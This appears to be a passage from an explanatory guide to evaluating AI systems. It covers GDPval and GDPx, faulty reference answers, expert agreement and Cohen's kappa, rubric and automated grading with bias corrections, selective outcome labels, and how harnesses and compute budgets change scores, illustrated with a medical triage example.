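To score a model, experts in the same occupation read the request and compared the model's work with the professional's, without being told which was which. Style sometimes revealed which work was the model's, and Grok's outputs occasionally included its name. Three experts judged each of three outputs per task, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. They rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, so grader error affects all these figures.

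A model could lose to the professional for reasons ranging from an ugly spreadsheet to a wrong diagnosis. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", and in 23% they thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

Professionals chose which parts of their jobs to turn into GDPval tasks, so the tasks are not a random sample of their work. They presumably preferred work that could be explained in writing and that they were free to share. Experts gave the released tasks an average of 4.5 out of 5 for how representative they were. This suggests that each task is typical, but the set can still miss large parts of a job. The released tasks involve 26 of the 41 broad work activities in O\*NET but only 208 of its 1,470 more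 specific tasks, or about 14%. Because every occupation has the same number of tasks, private detectives count for as much as registered nurses in the overall score. An estimate for the whole workforce would need weights, like those the triage company applied to its calls.

### Taking the context away

Patwardhan and colleagues note that GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that need proprietary software, personal data, a lot of unwritten know-how or communication with other people. Registered nurses are one of the 44 occupations, but the test doesn't include taking a phone call from a worried parent. Each task is also *one-shot*, meaning the model submits its work once and can't revise it after feedback, and the instructions cover the whole job.

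To see how much the instructions help, the team shortened them to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the short versions and had particular trouble working out the missing context. The test used only one model and an earlier version of the tasks, so its scores are not comparable with the main results. But the drop makes sense, because whoever wrote the full instructions had already done part of the job. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right thing to write.

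Full instructions are realistic for some tasks. Experts judged that 89% of the released tasks were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, and a junior accountant may well get a careful list from a manager. But members of the public who write to a triage assistant often leave out important details.

Some newer tests keep the gaps found in real assignments. *DAYJOB* (2026), from Surge AI, a company that sells training data for AI, includes 50 tax assignments with incomplete instructions and records that sometimes conflict. In one, a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Either date lets her avoid tax on up to $250,000 of gains. But she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale, so she could lose this tax break if the sale slips past August 2027.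 OpenAI's Astra failed to mention this risk in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it every time. An exam question would probably have asked about the deadline directly, which would have tested whether a model knows the rule but not whether it brings it up unprompted.

The best pass rate on the tax assignments was only 10.8%, partly because to pass, an attempt had to meet at least 95% of the criteria for its task.

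### Where GDPval stands now

Newer models have scored well above 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in 84.9% of comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3%. These figures count ties as successes. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard also reports wins alone, so it helps to check which figure a company is quoting.

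Artificial Analysis runs its own version on the 220 public tasks, giving models web browsing and other tools. It rates them on the Elo scale used in chess, in which a rating depends on who beats whom. On the usual version of the scale, a lead of 400 points means winning about ten comparisons in eleven. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1,000 and rated Claude Fable 5 at 1,818, which would mean that it beat the professionals nearly every time. But the judges were other AI models, and human experts might not have favored it so heavily.

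The firm has since tied the scale to a particular model instead of to people, so newer ratings can't be compared with that one. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so these three are too close to rank reliably.

In June this test made up 20% of the firm's overall index of model ability, more than any other test. The current index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, leaves it out, and the firm reports its results separately. For office work, the index now relies mostly on AA-Briefcase, which has 91 private tasks in four business scenarios. Keeping tasks private makes it harder to train models on them. GDPval's 220 public tasks have been available to model developers for more than a year.

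### GDPx, a test that models mostly fail

SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm with a paid newsletter, released a rival called GDPx in November 2026. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose 11 domains where they expect the best AI models to be most valuable: chip design, hardware design, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, quantitative trading, law, AI alignment and recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI). The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%.

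| | GDPval | GDPx |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | OpenAI | SemiAnalysis, with 14 data companies |
| Choice of domains | 44 occupations, by share of GDP and total wages | 11 domains, by expected commercial value of advanced AI |
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 206 |
| What counts as success | Work at least as good as a professional's | Work that meets the task's own standard |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 12% |
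| Later score | 84.9% (April 2026) | 19.3% (November 2026) |

GDPval's 84.9% and GDPx's 19.3% can both be right, because they measure different things. Someone who saw only one of these scores might think that AI had mastered professional work, or that it could barely do any.

A model succeeds on GDPval by matching a particular professional's work, even if both pieces of work have faults, while on GDPx it has to meet a fixed standard. A score of 19.3% alone doesn't show how many of the tasks a good lawyer or chip designer would pass.

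Kan and colleagues also wanted GDPx to be hard enough to rank future models. That is a sensible aim, but a score on a deliberately hard test can't show what share of ordinary work a model can do. Suppose a law firm has 100 typical jobs and a model does 80 of them well. If testers keep only the 20 it fails, the model's score falls from 80% to zero, although it is just as useful to the firm.

All-or-nothing marking can also produce low scores from fairly good work. In law and finance, GDPx gives no credit for partly correct work by default, and at launch nearly every model scored exactly zero in both. GDP.pdf, another test from Surge AI, has 1,275 criteria spread over 100 documents, or about 13 per task, and a model must meet all of a task's criteria to get credit. GPT-6 Astra led in September with 33.2% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, and its mistakes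 were independent, it would meet all 13 in about 34% of tasks (0.92^13). This marking suits a tax return, where one wrong figure can be costly, but it is too harsh for a draft that a senior colleague could correct in five minutes.

Safety filters block some models from attempting certain GDPx tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and the main ranking counts these refusals as failures. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that leaves out those domains and gives partial credit, and they think that people can reasonably argue for either. The main ranking is more useful to a laboratory that wants help with biology, since a model that refuses the work is no use to it. Someone who wants to know how capable the models are is better served by the other ranking.

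The tests also rank models differently. Meta's Muse Wonder Full is level with the leader on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, but Kan and colleagues found Meta "meaningfully behind" in the GDPx ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment. They found Muse Wonder Full the best available model for cybersecurity. Rankings tend to carry over from one dataset to another, as Hardt observed, but evidently less so when the datasets contain such different work.

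### How to choose the domains

Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose domains by share of GDP or from the O\*NET list. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models easily earn back their price, and they deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. They add that many tasks already can't justify the cost of a model like Fable 5.2. If they are right, adding property managers to a test won't reveal much about how fast the most advanced models are improving. They also think GDPval is outdated because OpenAI designed it before AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, were widely used.

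Patwardhan and colleagues instead wanted early evidence of how AI might affect the economy, because figures on adoption and growth arrive late. They also wanted to include work where few people use AI yet, which a test limited to the fields where AI is expected to earn the most can't do. The choice of domains for GDPx also depends on a revenue forecast, so GDPx will have left out the most important field if AI turns out to earn the most in insurance.

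The argument for GDPx is good for its stated goal of tracking the most advanced models, since a test on which the top models all score about the same doesn't help much with that. But commercial value is a poor guide to which tasks matter to the public. GDPval at least includes child and family social workers, whose mistakes can be terrible for a family without costing any company much money. Its rule for choosing occupations isn't neutral either, though, because ranking them by total wages leaves out unpaid carers and ignores how much harm a mistake would do.

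Both publishers have a commercial interest. SemiAnalysis sells research and is promoting GDPx as the successor to GDPval, while OpenAI sells some of the models it tested. That doesn't make either test wrong, and OpenAI's first results ranked a competitor's model first. But each publisher chose a rule that measures importance in money. Evaluators who care mainly about public harm could instead rank domains by how many people a system's decisions affect and how bad the errors would be. Emergency triage would then rank near the top, even if it were expected to make little money.

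## Deciding whether an output is good

After the triage company samples 600 calls and runs its assistant on them, someone has to mark the replies. The table shows five ways to mark the reply to the 58-year-old man whose chest has felt tight since breakfast.

| Way of grading | What the grader checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Whether the reply recommends an ambulance | Working out the right answers and checking them |
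| Expert judgment | Whether a doctor thinks the reply is good | A doctor's time for every reply |
| Rubric | Which items on a written list the reply satisfies | Writing a list for every message |
| Automated grader | The same as above, but a language model does the marking | Checking the grader against doctors |
| Later outcome | Whether he was having a heart attack, and what happened to him | Weeks or months of follow-up |

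The cheap methods still need experts. Doctors have to write the reference answers and rubrics, and someone has to measure how often an automated grader's judgments differ from the doctors'.

### Marking against a reference answer

Reference answers work best when each question has one right answer that a program can recognize. The program can then mark answers at almost no cost, and the same answers get the same marks no matter who runs the test. But those marks can be wrong in several ways.

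A correct answer may look different from the reference answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PHYBench, a set of physics problems. A rope ties three balls together, a fourth ball rests on top of them, and the problem is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the marking program compares how expressions are written, so it gave the model zero.

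A question may also leave out information needed to answer it. One problem in CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, is to find the energy of a quantum system, but it doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a model can do the physics correctly and still be marked wrong.

Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. Ansari and colleagues asked physicists to find the source of 308 apparent errors across six physics benchmarks. They traced 194 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grader, and only 19 to the model. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the auditors dropped 86 of the 202 questions.

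On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They would have missed a wrong answer that matched a wrong reference answer, so an audit like this will almost always raise the score. A fairer audit would also check a random sample of the answers that passed.

### Three benchmarks with faulty answers

SWE-Bench Pro tests whether models can make changes to existing software. It uses hidden test programs instead of reference answers, and a model succeeds if its code passes them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended it as a replacement for an older benchmark that had become contaminated. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation that July.

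In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each of these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable, some because the hidden tests check for the exact names that the original programmers chose.

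Suppose 30% of the items on a benchmark are faulty, so that no system can pass them. A system that solves 90% of the fair items scores 63% (0.7 × 90%), and a perfect system scores only 70%. Someone unaware of the faults would think the first system fails more than a third of the time, when it fails on only a tenth of the fair items. The faults also shrink the differences between systems. Two systems that solve 80% and 90% of the fair items would score 56% and 63%.

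On SWE-Bench Pro, however, the best pass rate had reached 80.3%, above this ceiling. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because the sound tasks can contribute only 70 points. Some broken tasks have tests that are too lax, so incomplete work passes. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often. A model could also pass an unfair test by guessing what it requires, or because it was trained on the original code. Faulty tests can therefore raise or lower a score, and knowing how many tasks are faulty isn't enough to correct it.

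FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and sometimes days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the corrected version, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

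Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Models ranked in a similar order on the new version, but all scored higher, and Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. The faulty version therefore showed reasonably well which model was best at this kind of mathematics, but understated how much of it AI could do.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Because the same formula can be written in different ways, they gave the systems specific values to put in, so that a program could check the resulting numbers. They didn't ask a language model to compare the formulas because they thought this would add another source of error.

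GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. At first the team thought it had got several more wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

As systems improve, a mismatch with the reference answer becomes weaker evidence that the system is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and a system gets 20 of the questions wrong. About 70 of the system's answers will differ from the reference answers, and roughly 50 of those mismatches will be caused by errors in the reference answers.

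The triage company should have two doctors write each reference answer independently and a third settle any differences. After the first run, doctors should recheck every message where several strong systems give the same answer and it differs from the reference. If the doctors change a reference answer, the company has to rescore every system.

### Asking experts, and measuring how far they agree

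Experts can judge work that has no single right answer. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) describes a test in which mathematicians referee AI solutions to ten research questions without knowing who produced them. They rate each solution as essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. These ratings can distinguish an elegant proof from one that is basically right but needs a month of repairs, which a reference answer couldn't do.

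Experts are slow and expensive, though. If a doctor takes five minutes over each reply, 600 replies take 50 hours, and the company has to pay for another 50 hours when it releases a new version. Experts also disagree, as they did in 29% of comparisons on GDPval.

Suppose two doctors each mark the same 200 replies as safe or unsafe.

| | Doctor B: safe | Doctor B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
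| Doctor A: safe | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| Doctor A: unsafe | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

They agree on 170 replies, or 85%. That sounds good, but two people who usually say "safe" would often agree even if they never read the replies. Doctor A says "safe" 85% of the time and doctor B 80% of the time. By chance alone, they would both say "safe" for 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, of replies and both say "unsafe" for 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%. Chance agreement is therefore 71%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

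kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71), or 0.48. Bean and colleagues used a version of kappa that assumes answers to a yes-or-no question match by chance half the time, which would give 0.70 for the same table. Readers who compare kappas from different studies need to know which version each study used.

Kappa is especially useful when bad replies are rare. Suppose the doctors agree that 190 replies are safe and two are unsafe, and each also objects to four replies that the other accepts. They agree on 96% of all replies but on only two of the ten that at least one of them considers unsafe, and kappa is only 0.31.

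A low kappa doesn't show why the doctors disagree, and only some of the causes can be fixed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* quotes the benchmark's creators, who attribute disagreement to unclear criteria and conversations, and to differences in specialty, communication style and risk tolerance.

To tell them apart, the company could slip 30 of the same replies back into each doctor's pile a few weeks later. A doctor who contradicts his own earlier marks is being careless or finds the instructions unclear. If both doctors are consistent but still differ from each other, they probably have different standards. It also helps to let them discuss their disagreements. If one doctor points out that the patient mentioned blood thinners, the other may realize she missed it and change her mark. But if one would send every baby with a mild fever to hospital and the other would wait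 a day, they may disagree even though both read the case correctly.

Adding graders reduces careless errors. If three doctors each misgrade 10% of replies through carelessness, independently of one another, the majority will be wrong on less than 3%. But when doctors disagree because their judgments differ, a majority vote hides the disagreement. The company should then report how many doctors accepted the reply, or score the assistant separately under each standard.

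### Rubrics and HealthBench

A *rubric* is a list of things a good reply should or shouldn't do. It replaces one large judgment with many small ones, which graders can usually make more consistently.

The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric, in which the model has to respond to the user's last message. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points and that the grader decides only whether the reply met it. The score is the total points for the criteria met,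 divided by the maximum a reply could earn.

A short rubric for the man with the tight chest might look like this.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tells him not to drive himself | +4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why in plain words | +3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests waiting to see if it passes | −10 | No | Yes | No |
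| Score out of 17 | | 13 (76%) | 7 (41%) | 7 (41%) |

Reply B tells him to call an ambulance but then says he could wait, and reply C never tells him to call one. Both score 41%, which doesn't sound disastrous. If the company is making a claim about missed emergencies, it should fail any reply that doesn't clearly tell him to get help, whatever else the reply gets right. *ClinConsensus* has a milder rule of this kind, which gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of a case's 30 criteria.

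Rubric criteria need careful wording. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) includes the instructions its researchers gave to a language model that writes rubrics. Under these instructions, each criterion must have a yes-or-no answer and describe a result, not a step in the process. It should also be specific, such as "The answer correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" instead of "mentions the creatinine value". For decisions that affect safety, one criterion must check that a dangerous recommendation is absent. The model must also verify the reference answer before copying its conclusions, which seems wise because reference answers often turn out to be wrong.

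Rubrics cover only what their writers thought of, so a reply may lose no points for dangerous advice that nobody anticipated. Rubrics can also reward padding, since every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. Penalties reduce this problem. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes two commercial medical benchmarks, one on pathology reports and one on clinical-trial documents, in which penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models.

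HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor, covers clinicians' work in consultations about care, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. Physicians wrote the conversations and rubrics, and other physicians reviewed them in several stages. The standard score is adjusted for the length of the reply, according to LLM Reference, a website that lists benchmark results. This makes it harder for a model to gain points by writing more, but adjusted and unadjusted scores aren't comparable.

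OpenAI supplements rubrics with physicians' judgments. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports results from benchmarks and from a separate panel of physicians, who compared replies directly across 3,500 reviewed responses. Physicians who read whole replies can notice faults that no rubric criterion mentions. The results would be more convincing if someone other than OpenAI had run the panel.

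### Automated graders

Physicians can't mark thousands of replies against almost 49,000 criteria every time a company releases a model, so HealthBench uses the model GPT-4.1 to grade them. *EvidenceAgentBench* reports that GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was 0.709 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to how well the grader identifies met and unmet criteria and has a maximum of 1. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the check with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and got 0.698. Physicians' agreement with one another was 0.672.

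Both graders agree with a physician about as well as another physician does. That is good enough for many purposes but a fairly low standard, since the physicians agreed with one another only 55% to 75% of the time.

Two graders with similar agreement can still give different scores. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on the 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. The researchers therefore compared models only under the same grader and didn't compare their results with published HealthBench scores. A company that changes its grader between two versions of its product may report an improvement that came entirely from the new grader.

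An automated grader may also favor long replies, polished replies or replies from its own model family. The triage company can test for a length bias by adding a paragraph of true but useless text to 100 replies. If the grader passed 60 of them before and passes 68 afterwards, it is rewarding length. The company can test for a bias towards polish in the same way, by rewriting the same advice with neat headings or in clumsy sentences.

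A grader's bias towards models from its own family is harder to measure. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two graders mark answers from two models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with known answers. One of the graders, Gemma 4 31B, belongs to the same family as one of the models. The table gives the biology results as *J*, the share of right answers the grader passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. *J* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that marks at random.

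| Grader | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |

Gemma 4 was much worse at separating right from wrong in Gemma 3's answers than in the other model's. Mistral Large, which comes from a different company, had the same difficulty, so the cause was probably something in Gemma 3's answers that made them hard for any grader to mark, rather than family bias. In mathematics, Gemma 4 graded both models' answers almost equally well, at 0.64 and 0.67. It is therefore worth testing a suspicion of family bias with an unrelated grader, and having people mark some of the answers, before drawing a conclusion.

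### Correcting an automated grader

Suppose the triage company's automated grader passes 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. If half of an assistant's replies are good, the grader passes 55% of them all (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%). If 60% are good, it passes 62% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20%), so the pass rate rises by only seven points when the share of good replies rises by ten.

This grader scores an assistant too high if fewer than two-thirds of its replies are good, and too low if more than two-thirds are. For example, an assistant with 95% good replies would score only 86.5%.

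Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed pass rate − pass rate for bad replies) ÷ (pass rate for good replies − pass rate for bad replies)

For the second assistant, this is (0.62 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60, which is right. The denominator is J.

To use the formula, the company has to know the grader's two pass rates, so it needs some replies marked by both the grader and doctors. Suppose the grader marks 10,000 replies, and doctors mark a random 200 of them and find 120 good and 80 bad. Using the method of Lee and colleagues, the company would estimate that 60% of replies are good, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 percentage points either way. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small sample the doctors marked.

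The doctors' 200 marks alone would also give an estimate of 60%, plus or minus about 7 points. So in this example the correction removes the bias, but the other 9,800 automated marks add almost no precision. Lee and colleagues find that their method is more precise than human marking alone only for some combinations of grader quality and true rate.

Another method, PPI++, often makes better use of the same marks. Fiedler gives the formula:

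estimate = doctors' pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on all replies − grader's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose doctors pass 58% of the 200 replies, while the grader passes 61% of the same replies and 62% of all 10,000. By the grader's marks, the sample was slightly harder than the full set, so the estimate should rise a little. The company chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and λ is larger when the grader is better. With the error rates in this example, λ is about 0.7, so the estimate is 58 + 0.7 × 1, or 58.7%. The margin of error falls to about 5 points, roughly what the company would get if doctors marked 400 replies.

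Both methods can fail if the company reuses one assistant's sample to correct another's score. Lee and colleagues like the 1978 formula partly because it still works when the share of good replies differs between the human-marked sample and the test. That holds only if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether a reply is good. Fiedler's results for biology show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

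Suppose 60% of assistant A's replies are good and 50% of assistant B's are. The grader passes 90% of good replies from either assistant, but it passes 20% of A's bad replies and 45% of B's, because B writes more fluently. The grader then gives A 62% and B 67.5%. If the company corrects both scores with the error rates it measured on A, A gets 60% and B gets about 68%. The correction widens B's lead from 5.5 points to about 8, even though A is better. Fiedler found a real case in which a shared correction ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

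Doctors should therefore mark a sample from every assistant in the comparison and check J before anyone applies the 1978 formula. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when grading Gemma 3's biology answers. Dividing by a J that low makes any error in the numerator about 11 times larger, so it would be better to find another grader.

These corrections treat the human marks as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. A corrected score therefore estimates how the doctors would have marked all 10,000 replies, including any mistakes they would have made.

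### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes evaluators can wait and see what happens, which works well for forecasting. If an AI system gives a bill a 70% chance of passing by March, evaluators can check in April whether it passed, without asking an expert whether the forecast sounded sensible.

For medical advice, outcomes can reveal things that a doctor reading the conversation could not know, such as that an ordinary-sounding headache was a bleed in the brain. But the company has to wait for outcomes and obtain hospital records, and by the time it has enough cases it may have replaced the model. A man with a serious heart problem may also stay at home and recover by luck, so one good outcome is weak evidence that the advice was good. The advice can also change the outcome. If the assistant sends someone to hospital early enough to prevent a heart attack, the records may show no heart attack,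 and the advice may look unnecessary.

Outcomes are also missing for some people, and not at random. Bank loans have the same selective labels problem as bail, because a bank can only see whether someone repays if it lends to them.

Suppose a bank approved 700 of 1,000 loan applicants last year, and 630 of those 700 repaid, a rate of 90%. The bank wants to know whether a new AI system would have chosen better. The system would also have approved 700 applicants, including 600 the bank approved, of whom 558 repaid. The bank turned down the other 100, so it doesn't know whether they would have repaid. The system's repayment rate could therefore be anywhere from about 80%, if none of them would have repaid, to 94%, if all of them would have. The bank can't tell from its records whether the system would have done better than its own 90%.

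Counting the missing 100 as failures because the bank refused them would be a mistake. The system would score 80% only because it disagreed with the bank, and the easiest way to raise that score would be to copy the bank's old decisions, including the bad ones.

The bank's records show that it approved 100 people whom the system would have refused, and 72 of them repaid. The bank also refused 100 people whom the system would have approved, so the system is better if more than 72 of those would have repaid. To find out, the bank could lend to a random 50 of the next 100 applicants whom it would refuse and the system would approve. If 40 of the 50 repay, that is some evidence that the system is better, but 50 loans are too few to be sure.

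A court can't release defendants at random to test a tool. But if it assigns cases to judges at random, lenient judges will release some people whom stricter judges would have detained. These people's records supply some of the missing outcomes, but none for defendants whom every judge would detain.

People the triage assistant sends to hospital get examined, but most people it tells to stay at home don't, so the company will hear about needless visits much more reliably than about missed emergencies. To find out what happened to the people who stayed at home, the company can phone a random sample of them a week later. When someone doesn't answer, it can look for hospital records or contact a relative, since the people who don't answer may be the ones who became seriously ill.

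## Running the system under test

The replies that the doctors mark depend on how the company ran the assistant. The same model may recommend an ambulance under one set of instructions and an ordinary appointment under another. Before the first run, the company should write down every setting that could change a reply and keep them the same throughout the test.

| Setting | What to record for the triage assistant |
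|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and the dates of the test |
| Instructions | The full text, including how the assistant must word its recommendation |
| Tools | The clinic directory, web search and anything else it can reach |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model works through a problem before it replies |
| Limits | The most time, text and money it can spend on one conversation |
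| Attempts | How many replies it gives to each message, and which one counts |
| Refusals and errors | Whether they count as wrong, get another try or drop out of the score |

Artificial Analysis publishes much of this for its index, such as how many times it repeats each test and whether models can use tools. Academic studies often leave it out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited evaluations of language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of the test. Of the papers that tested models with an adjustable reasoning setting, 21.2% reported whether it was on.

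### How far the settings move a score

The required answer format can affect results a lot. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies, but they required it to pick one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave five other models an asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it all 25 times when it answered in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended it 4 times when picking a letter and 25 times in its own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

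Letters don't always make models look worse than they are, because the team got the opposite result when it ran the original study's own 60 cases. The 52% figure came from only four of those cases, each in 16 versions. On the basic versions of the four, six models recommended too little care in 17% of replies to the original prompts, and in 50% when they answered patient-style messages in their own words. In every free-text failure, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the graders counted as less urgent than going to the emergency department now. The team couldn't test ChatGPT Health, so the 52% may be right for that product in that format, but it is a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. The triage company should test its assistant with the wording and answer format that its users will see.

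The *harness*, or scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools and manages long conversations. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested three harnesses on general-assistant questions that require browsing and reading files. Across them, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions varied by 28 percentage points.

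Differences like these may partly be luck, because most comparisons of harnesses run each combination of model and harness only once. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically changed 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness was best for every model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two with one model on the larger task set, but 14 points higher than one of them with another model on the hardest tasks.

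Starace's larger gap may come partly from the tools, since the harness that did worst with Opus on the harder questions had a web browser, while the other two had web search. The harness evidently matters a lot for some combinations of model and task and hardly at all for others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) sensibly recommends testing a model in several harnesses to learn about the model itself, and treating the harness as part of the product when evaluating a product.

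The choice of harness may change the cost of a test even when the score stays the same. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the harness explained far less of the variation in success than the model did. But Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per solved task in one harness and 1.3 million in another. Companies usually pay by the token, so the first harness would cost about twice as much per solved task.

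### Low scores from poor setups and high scores from costly ones

A model may fail a task because it ran out of inference compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger compute budgets than usual.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
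| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

A low score on FrontierMath might mean only that the tester gave the model too few resources, but a low score on HealthBench probably has some other cause. Twelve problems is a very small sample, and the gains varied widely between models. A poor connection between a harness and a benchmark can lower scores even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Before concluding that a model can't do a task, the tester should read some of the failed attempts to see whether the model ran out of time, lost access to a tool or gave a good answer in the wrong format.

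Generous setups cause the opposite problem and overstate performance. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to the same question and gave credit if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised scores by about 9 points when the models got no feedback and by 25 when they were told whether each answer was correct. Someone asking an assistant about chest pain can't give it that feedback. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, so counting the best answer overstates the quality of the final one.

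A generous test is still the right way to find out what someone with money and patience could get a model to do, which matters if the worry is misuse. But if the triage company tests its assistant at the highest reasoning effort, where replies take two minutes, and then launches it at the lowest effort because users won't wait, the score won't show how well the launched version performs.

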